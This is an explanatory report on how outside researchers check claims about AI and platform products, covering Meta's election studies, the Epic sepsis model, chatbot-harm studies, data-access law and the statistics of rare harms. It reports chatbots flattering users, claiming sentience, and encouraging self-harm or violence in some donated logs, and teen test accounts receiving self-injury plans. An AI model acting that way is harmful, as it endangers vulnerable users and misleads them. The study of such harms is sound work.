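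Meta also controlled the product. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. So for part of the experiment, the algorithmic feed was an emergency version. In a different dataset supplied by Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after election day.

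As a rough calculation, if the chronological feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content, the algorithmic feed contained about 59. If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have shown about 78 units, a gap of 22 per cent instead of 41. The changes covered only part of the experiment, so the true gap probably lies between those two figures. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election rumours could have hidden an even larger effect from the changes. On these figures, the normal algorithm would still show less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than readers of the original paper would have thought.

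Meta's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) described the "break the glass" measures in general terms two years before the experiment's results appeared, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues go too far in calling the changes secret. But the public still does not have the dates and effects of most of the measures. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, draws on a leaked congressional memo that he helped write and that covers 12 of the 63 measures. Facebook withdrew one measure against voter-fraud claims on 30 November and several others in early December, so the feed changed again before the experiment ended.

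Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions and had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. If Meta was open with them, the researchers share the blame for leaving the changes out. Holden Thorp, editor in chief of *Science*, saw no need for a correction but published an editorial to warn readers.

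A company can also overstate what a careful study found. When the first papers appeared, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented them as evidence that its platforms do little to polarise people. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, Talia Stroud, one of the project's two academic leaders, said the conclusions "don't support all of those statements".

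### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is one AI product for which the producer's figure can be compared with many outside figures. The software scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic patient records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

The usual measure of such a model is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital and got 0.63.

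The model's alerts were also a burden. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported that nearly one in five patients set one off. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reported that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model caught 22 of them, missed 44, and raised about 159 false alarms, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

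Epic disputed the study. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's complaint that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. A different threshold would change the number of alerts but not the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic had a better point in its correspondence with the Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organisation. Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports the company's objection that the researchers had defined sepsis differently.

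The definition explains part of the gap, but in a way that favours the Michigan team. Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis at the moment clinicians recognised it, and antibiotic orders were among its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by relying on those orders. In a later study, which the university described in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024), the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before treatment or tests had begun.

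One hospital's results could be due to chance, so results from elsewhere matter. Patel and colleagues combined three outside studies of the sepsis model, covering more than 900,000 patients, and also combined outside studies of other Epic models.

| Epic model | AUROC that Epic reported | Combined outside AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
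| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Every outside figure is lower, but the gaps range from trivial to large. Bias is only one possible reason, because models tend to do worse on patients unlike those in their training data, and some of the outside studies covered unusual groups, such as people with advanced cancer. Outside estimates for the sepsis model also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83, so at least one outside estimate was as good as Epic's best.

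Epic rebuilt the model in 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first version. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

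A large outside test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the producer's figures were fair and even modest. The new version beat the old one at every site, but it still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Following Epic's advice, they left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, which removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study was not designed to test whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using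 the old version.

### Independent researchers have interests too

A university researcher who shows that a famous product fails can expect more attention than one who shows that it works roughly as advertised. Some outsiders also have financial interests. Lawyers preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers paid Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Researchers may also depend on funding from a foundation that campaigns on their subject, or have spent years arguing for one side.

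The Cochrane ratio of 1.27 compares sponsored studies with other studies, so it doesn't show how far sponsored studies are from the truth. If some independent researchers are biased against the products they study, that bias accounts for part of the gap.

Critics of industry influence can have industry ties themselves. Two of the four researchers behind the 2026 study of social media research had accepted conference accommodation from Google or Meta, and one had been named on a $50,000 Meta grant, though he received no money from it. They disclosed these ties but did not release their data, because they could not anonymise the scientists in it, so outsiders cannot easily check the 49 per cent figure.

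Studies that involve the producer can also be much better equipped. Meta placed invitations in the feeds of 10.6 million Facebook users and matched participants to its own records. The resulting Facebook sample was more than ten times larger than that of any earlier experiment of its kind known to Allcott and colleagues, which allowed a more precise estimate. An earlier, smaller experiment had found that leaving Facebook made people's political opinions less polarised, by 0.10 standard deviations. The Meta collaboration found no significant effect and could rule out one larger than 0.04. The difference in results is not necessarily due to Meta's involvement, because the larger study also took place in a presidential election year and asked about different issues.

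Even so, outsiders' interests vary, and outsiders can contradict one another, as happened with the sepsis model. A producer, by contrast, usually benefits from favorable findings and often holds the only data that could prove it wrong.

### Where preregistration falls short

Most safeguards against a biased company also work against a biased critic. Companies and critics should both disclose their funders, past grants and paid legal work. Journals should check these disclosures, because voluntary disclosure missed most of the ties in social media research. Both sides should also use the same statistical threshold for benefits and harms, and let a rival team rerun the analysis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also want journals to stop exempting company experiments from independent ethical review. If companies had to seek approval and register each study, outsiders could count how many were never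 published.

*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before seeing the results. In the election project, Allcott and colleagues fixed their threshold in advance, so Meta could not tighten it later to hide the vote result, nor could the academics loosen it to attract press coverage.

A public analysis plan can't make up for a poor study design, and researchers can depart from the plan. One of the 2020 election studies disclosed about three dozen deviations. Among the heavily cited medical trials, 89 per cent of those with a public plan favoured the sponsor, as did 88 per cent of those without one. A company can also look through its own logs first and propose a joint study only if it likes what it sees. *Registered reports*, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish whatever the result, do not prevent this. They may even encourage it, because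 they guarantee publication of a result the company already expects.

Insisting strictly on preregistration can also disadvantage independent researchers. They often reanalyse existing records because they have little access to new data, and some advocates of preregistration regard such work as merely exploratory. A careful independent study of old data may then rank below a company's preregistered experiment, even if the company made its most important choices before writing the plan.

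A researcher's plan also does not bind the company that runs the product. Guess and colleagues preregistered their experiment, but Meta had no duty to register changes to the feed. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes consistently. Researchers would then at least know what they had been studying. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, raises a problem that disclosure would not solve. He doubts the value of even rigorous one-off online experiments, because the platforms change so quickly that the findings soon go out of date.

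## Where can outside researchers get their data?

Outside researchers studying how a chatbot affects people can rarely get the company's logs, so they mostly collect their own data or get it from users and institutions. Each source leaves out different people, which limits what researchers can conclude.

| Source | Who is missing | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs donated by users | Users who deleted their logs, distrust researchers or see nothing wrong | How the product behaved in those conversations | How common that behaviour is |
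| Reports of harm | People who came to no harm, or never connected it with the product | That a kind of harm may exist and deserves study | How often it happens or what caused it |
| Researchers' test accounts | All real users | How the product answers chosen prompts | What happens to people afterwards |
| Surveys and panels | People who decline, drop out or are too ill to answer | How many people say they use a product, and how they say their lives change | What the product told them |
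| Records of hospitals, schools and insurers | People who never came to the institution's notice | Outcomes that don't depend on anyone's memory | Often, whether the person used the product |
| Data released by the producer | Former users and people who never used the product | Patterns across millions of users | Anything that depends on records the producer left out |

### Chat logs that users donate

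In a data donation, users hand their own records to researchers. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some participants uploaded their logs through an online survey. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, supplied the other logs after removing identifying details. The team kept only English-language logs that showed signs of delusion.

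The researchers wrote 28 labels for messages, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings", and had a Google language model apply them. In a validation sample, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time. Two researchers also read every message the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages labelled suicidal but only 82 of the 133 labelled violent. This check removed false alarms but could not find messages the model had missed.

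The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 per cent of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in either 17 or 33 per cent of cases, as the paper gives both figures.

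These logs are strong evidence that chatbots behaved this way with some very vulnerable people, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour was unusual, because the team had no logs from ordinary users for comparison. The team found sycophancy in at least 70 per cent of chatbot messages, for example, but it counted summarising what the user had just said as a form of sycophancy, and chatbots do that with almost everybody. Conversations ran more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to declare love.

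Donated logs cannot show how common a harm is, even if thousands of people donate. Let $p$ be the share of all users who came to harm, $a$ the chance that a harmed user donates, and $b$ the chance that any other user does. The share of donors who came to harm is then

$$s = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose that 1 per cent of users came to harm, and that 1 in 1,000 of them donate their data, compared with 1 in 100,000 of other users. About half of the donors will then be people who came to harm. Moore and colleagues looked for people who felt harmed, so the donation rate among other users was practically zero, and nearly all the donors would have been people who came to harm, whatever their share of all users.

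Some people in the worst condition are probably missing too, since someone who still believes a chatbot has chosen them as a prophet has little reason to join a study of harm. Only four participants gave their age and sex. The logs also lacked some facts that only the producer holds. The team could not tell which model nine of the 19 people had been talking to. Most of the chats it could identify were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI had supported the research with a gift and free computing credits.

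### Reports from users and families

Reports can cover more people than chat logs because writing a short account of what happened is easier than handing over months of private conversation. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied responses to a form on the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 185 reports, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

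Pairs of clinicians read the 185 reports and judged that 102 clearly described delusions. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the belief. Of all the reports, 57 per cent mentioned isolation, 33 per cent the breakdown of a relationship and 17 per cent the loss of a job. Four described a suicide. Delusions were difficult to identify from a few paragraphs, and the paired clinicians agreed only 71 per cent of the time before a third settled the disagreements.

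The results also depended on who was reporting. Loss of insight, where the person no longer recognised that something was wrong, appeared in other people's accounts more often than in users' own, by 38 percentage points. A person in the middle of a delusion can't easily report it, but families may write in mainly about the most severe cases, so neither set of accounts can reliably correct the other.

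Eighty-six reports dated the start of the harm, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations the same month. This timing is a *safety signal*, a pattern in reports that suggests a harm and calls for a proper study without proving a cause. But ChatGPT was also gaining users at the time, and a form that opened in August 2025 would attract people with recent problems. Morrin and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary signal detection.

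The 185 reports do not independently confirm the donated logs, because the same support group supplied all the reports and some of the logs, and some people may appear in both. The group's chief executive is one of the paper's authors, and two other authors have OpenAI funding for separate research. They disclosed these interests, which could bias the paper in opposite directions.

### Test accounts

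Researchers can also open accounts and pose as users. *Fortune* (2026) reported that when a watchdog group's researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers in an earlier test, ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour and then gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

A larger test followed the launch of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of protections that OpenAI applies to accounts it knows or estimates belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer and ran the same prompts again after the launch. Its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them from before the launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance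 that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

| Share of responses to the 201 prompts that: | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

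The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for children and stressed that it had missed more than one in four warranted referrals. But it had already missed 23 per cent before the launch, and the difference of about six prompts out of 201 could easily be chance. The disappearance of hotlines from about 20 responses is harder to dismiss. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent on depression and from 88 to 77 per cent on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4 to 58 per cent on substance use.

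OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be true, because a total can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT, when OpenAI recognises more of them as teenagers, or when ChatGPT offers help where nobody needs it. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which called for one. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish the share of crisis conversations that included a hotline and let someone else check which conversations it counted.

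The two sides also disagreed about alerts to parents. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. The project's only four alerts came from accounts that testers had used for weeks, so the institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

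OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. It added this requirement to its help pages only after reading the institute's draft. Accounts in use for weeks had both a long history and an established link, so either could explain their alerts. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, which counts against OpenAI's explanation, but it did not publish how many. Researchers could largely settle the question by linking some new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations.

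A similar problem affects the test of age prediction. Testers spent seven days describing middle-school life on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never switched the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks. Outsiders can waste much of a test if they don't know how the product is meant to work, and the producer may explain this only after seeing the results.

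The institute acknowledges another weakness in its before-and-after design. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new protections may not have caused the differences. The institute also did not measure how consistently its raters scored the responses. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, though OpenAI had no editorial say over this assessment. Because no teenagers took part, the tests show which responses contained a hotline number but not whether a frightened teenager would have called it.

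### Surveys, panels and institutional records

Surveys reach people who have no complaint, including those who have never used a chatbot, so they are the natural source for estimating how common a habit is. But the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Moore and colleagues cite one survey in which 13 per cent of American teenagers used generative AI for emotional support and another in which 52 per cent regularly used AI for companionship. A teenager who chats with an invented character every evening might answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

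A *panel* questions the same people repeatedly, so it can detect slow changes. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, ran one over six months with 18 American adults who already used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. They recruited through flyers, a TikTok video and professional and community networks. All 18 gave an interview, but only eight kept the four-week diary. Many had started with practical tasks and gradually began confiding in the chatbots, and one could not remember how the confiding began. Participants described comfort as well as dependency.

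The study also recorded what people might have done without the chatbot, which chat logs and test accounts don't usually reveal. Several participants had given up therapy or could not afford it, so for them a realistic comparison may be between a chatbot and no help. But the study included only eighteen regular users and excluded anyone who had tried a chatbot and quit, so it cannot show how many people benefit.

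Institutional records don't rely on people's memories. Hospitals hold diagnoses, schools hold marks and attendance, and insurers hold claims. These records are most useful when the institution itself bought the product, as with the Epic sepsis model, because the institution then knows when and where the software was in use. A patient's own chatbot use usually appears in the records only if somebody asked about it and wrote down the answer. Moore and colleagues cite a search of a large set of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part. That figure omits patients whose psychiatrists did not ask about chatbots and people who never saw a psychiatrist.

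Researchers could learn more by linking these sources. A panel member might agree to share both chat logs and medical records, which would let researchers compare what the chatbot said with what happened later. But each extra request for consent makes some participants drop out, and those who remain will be less typical.

### How companies can obstruct outside research

Company rules can restrict even researchers who never ask for company data. OpenAI's terms of use have required users to register with accurate details and forbidden them to extract the chatbot's output automatically, so an adult posing as a 13-year-old risks losing the account. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension recorded the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook cited privacy, though the volunteers had chosen to install the extension.

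Companies can also sue outside researchers. In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, over its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. A small university team might drop a project rather than pay for a legal defence, even if it expected to win.

Companies sometimes withdraw access they once gave researchers. X ended free research use of its interface for requesting data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was lead author on a British taskforce's report on the problem, which found that significant barriers still hamper research on subjects such as children's well-being (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving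 access to social media data*). Chatbot companies have had less access to withdraw, since most conversations were never public.

Access is of little use if the data are wrong. Social Science One, a partnership between academics and Facebook, gave researchers a huge dataset on the links people shared. In 2021, Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not determine. An Italian researcher, Fabio Giglietto, had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Some researchers had already spent months or years on the data, and without the published report the mistake might have lasted much longer.

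Longpre and colleagues proposed one remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked AI companies to make a voluntary promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers test products in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Because a company that decides who acts in good faith could exclude its critics, they also suggested letting universities or other independent bodies approve researchers.

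Legislation could make such protection binding. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which American senators introduced in 2021, would have shielded researchers who collected public data from platforms, provided they used privacy safeguards. It did not pass. A law for chatbot research would need different wording because most of the useful data is private. It would have to protect test accounts and the handling of logs that users donate, while still letting companies act against people who call themselves researchers to copy a model or steal data.

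### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone further by giving some researchers a legal right to company data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, points out that before the Act, access depended on what companies volunteered. Many of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland.

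The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers check whether publicly accessible data would answer their question. If so, they ask the company directly under Article 40(12), which is also open to non-profit organisations. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data.
2. If they need internal data, they apply under Article 40(4) to become *vetted researchers*. They must also belong to a research organisation and undertake to publish their results free of charge. They can live anywhere, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, but must study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to minors or to mental well-being.
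3. They can apply through the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the company has its European base makes the decision.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request and sets the technical and legal terms of access. The company may have to provide the data through a secure computing environment and document what they contain.
5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on only two grounds. It can say that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

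A company therefore cannot refuse just because a study might embarrass it, though its lawyers have considerable room to argue that the data is "confidential information". The meaning of "data" is also open to dispute. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that the law never defines the word and that platforms read it narrowly, as anonymised totals in ready-made datasets. Such totals would be nearly useless for a study like that of Moore and colleagues, who needed to read what the chatbot had said.

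Researchers could not use their right to internal data until October 2025, after the Commission adopted detailed rules that July, and the process started slowly. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on 28 October, the day the online portal opened. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator told the team that it had failed on five of seven points. For example, it had not proved its vetted status or shown in enough detail that it was free of commercial interests. Inexperience does not obviously explain the result, since two of the team's members had taken part in an official pilot of the procedure.

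By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had received any data, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). By September, however, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

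On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT under these rules, the first generative AI service to be included. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to obtain ChatGPT's data. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for chatbots and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU. The designation may therefore not cover personal conversations that never trigger a web search.

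It is unclear whether the right covers those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, which would help researchers who ask for data about it. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its private messages. Researchers will probably get little ChatGPT data through the route for public data, because users rarely publish their conversations.

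### The privacy objection

Conversations with a chatbot can be more intimate than medical records, and users did not write them for researchers. Giving outside researchers access to personal data can lead to its misuse, as happened in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. An academic's quiz app attracted about 270,000 Facebook users and also collected data about their friends. A political consultancy obtained information on up to 87 million people, nearly all of whom had not consented.

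Companies cannot treat the privacy objection as absolute when they already have people read users' conversations, as OpenAI does through its contractors. Outside access adds readers and therefore risk, but the practical question is what rules those readers must follow. It also matters whose interests a restriction protects. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, wants safeguards for both users' privacy and companies' legitimate interests. A company may cite its users' privacy when it is worried about its own reputation.

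The simplest way to address privacy is to get consent, as data donation does. But a donor who writes about a divorce also shares private details about a former husband who hasn't consented. Removing names helps only partly, because a distinctive story can identify someone, especially if a newspaper has already reported it. Moore and colleagues, some of whose participants had appeared in the press, decided not to release the full logs. That protects the participants but prevents other researchers from fully checking the labelling.

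A *secure room* lets researchers see detailed records without taking them away. Researchers work on a controlled computer, often remotely, and staff inspect the results before releasing them. National statistics offices have used such arrangements for decades. Secure rooms are expensive and slow, and the researchers still see the records. If the company runs the room, it may also learn what the researchers are looking for before they publish.

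Another option is to keep the data inside the company and run the researchers' queries there, so that only totals come out. Totals can still reveal individuals. If a query finds 12 people with signs of psychosis in a town, and the same query without dentists finds 11, everybody who knows the town's only dentist has learned something. *Differential privacy* protects against this by adding random noise to each answer. In a standard version for counting people, the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is

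$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise is typically about 14 people. That hardly matters for a count of 560,000, but it swamps a count of 12, and evaluators of rare harms often work with counts that small.

Queries run inside the company also make missing data hard to detect, especially when privacy protections are stronger. Researchers who never see individual records are unlikely to notice if half the users are missing, as happened with Social Science One. For rare and serious harms, a secure room run by a public body would be better, provided that an outside auditor can compare its data with the company's original records.

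## How are rare harms detected and turned into rates?

Researchers with perfectly good data can still miss a rare harm because they have studied too few people. If a harm strikes a share $p$ of users, the chance that a study of $n$ users contains no case at all is

$$P(\text{no cases}) = (1-p)^n$$

Suppose Wren, the invented chatbot, triggers a psychotic episode in 1 user in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people then has about a 74 per cent chance of including no episodes. Researchers need about 30,000 people for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

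### The rule of three and sample sizes

A trial that finds no cases still limits how common the harm can be. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ at which the chance of seeing nothing falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The *rule of three* gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about $3/n$ for the rate of a harm that occurred in none of $n$ testers. If none of 3,000 testers comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would be 800,000 people among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The rule assumes that the researchers recognise every case. If they would miss half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$.

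Seeing a single case means little if the harm also happens without the product, so an evaluator needs a comparison group. If the rates in the two groups are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent *power*, which is the chance that the study would detect a real difference of this size. A study needs about 23,500 people in each group to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 cases per 1,000, and about 235,000 in each to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 per 10,000. The 2020 election experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users, would have been too small to detect either.

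### Signals in voluntary reports

Drug trials run into the same arithmetic, so regulators collect reports of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and manufacturers once a drug is on sale. They cannot turn these reports into a rate, because they don't know how many reactions went unreported and often don't know how many people took the drug. Instead they check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The standard measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*:

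$$PRR = \frac{\text{share of reports about this product that mention the harm}}{\text{share of reports about other products that mention the harm}}$$

Suppose a public body collected complaints about chatbots and received these:

| | Reports that mention psychosis | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wren | 40 | 200 |
| Other chatbots | 50 | 1,000 |

Psychosis appears in 20 per cent of the reports about Wren and 5 per cent of the others, so the ratio is 4. A common rule of thumb in drug safety is that a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation. Wren would easily qualify, so clinicians would then read the 40 reports, look for duplicates and other causes of the psychosis, and decide whether to ask for a proper study.

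The ratio of 4 does not mean that Wren is four times as dangerous. If Wren has 10 million users and the other chatbots have 5 million between them, Wren has 4 psychosis reports per million users and the others have 10. The ratio also depends on unrelated complaints. If Wren's company fixed a billing fault and this removed 100 complaints, the ratio would rise to 8 with no new cases of psychosis. If a new billing fault added 600 complaints, the ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear.

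A collection that contains only accounts of psychological harm, such as the Human Line Project's 185 reports, has no ordinary complaints to compare them with. Publicity can distort even a broad collection, since a news story about chatbots and psychosis will prompt people to report such cases.

### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Most public records of AI harm come from the news. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who submit articles and on human editors. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to group and classify news stories. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched both sources for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD monitor.

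After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Almost the whole increase consisted of repeated coverage and general articles. Even a clean count could have risen for reasons other than more dangerous chatbots:

- Far more people were using chatbots.
- Families who had read about earlier cases were more likely to check a dead relative's chats.
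- Lawsuits brought older deaths into the news.
- Editors had become interested in the subject.

The monitor's software may also count the same harm twice because it processes news in four-day windows. If an article about a January death appears in June, the software may record the death as a second incident.

The AI Incident Database gave 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful events rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two general entries account for nearly all of that increase. One was OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, which the software had added to a list of individual cases.

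These databases also miss most harm. Somebody must notice the harm, connect it with AI, record it and tell someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, which must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. A shocking death in an English-speaking country has a good chance of being included, but harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes elsewhere has very little.

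Mengesha and colleagues turned counts into rates by estimating *exposure*, the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. They estimated that American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these in the first year and 4 million in the second. Bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the rate per conversation fell from 60 to 33 per cent.

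The increase in exposure is believable, but the fall in the rate is largely an assumption. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's own results on difficult test conversations to every chatbot, assuming that 60 per cent of responses were bad until July 2025, 20 per cent in the next two months and 8 per cent after that. Ordinary conversations are probably easier than the test cases, and other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace. The researchers give a probability of only 59 per cent to their conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell.

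The rate also depends on the unit of exposure, which for a chatbot could be users, hours, conversations or messages. If people start spending twice as long with Wren and the risk per hour stays the same, the risk per user doubles. An evaluator who reports only the hourly rate would miss the increase.

### Crash reports for driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best existing example of turning rare harms into rates, because companies count the miles, the law requires crash reports, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison.

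California provided an early source of data by requiring companies that tested automated cars on its public roads to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, occasions when the system gave up control or the human test driver took over. The number of disengagements per mile is not a reliable way to compare companies' safety, because it rises when a company tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt and falls when it tests on quiet suburban roads instead of downtown. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the reports also left out private roads, simulations and some driving outside California. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

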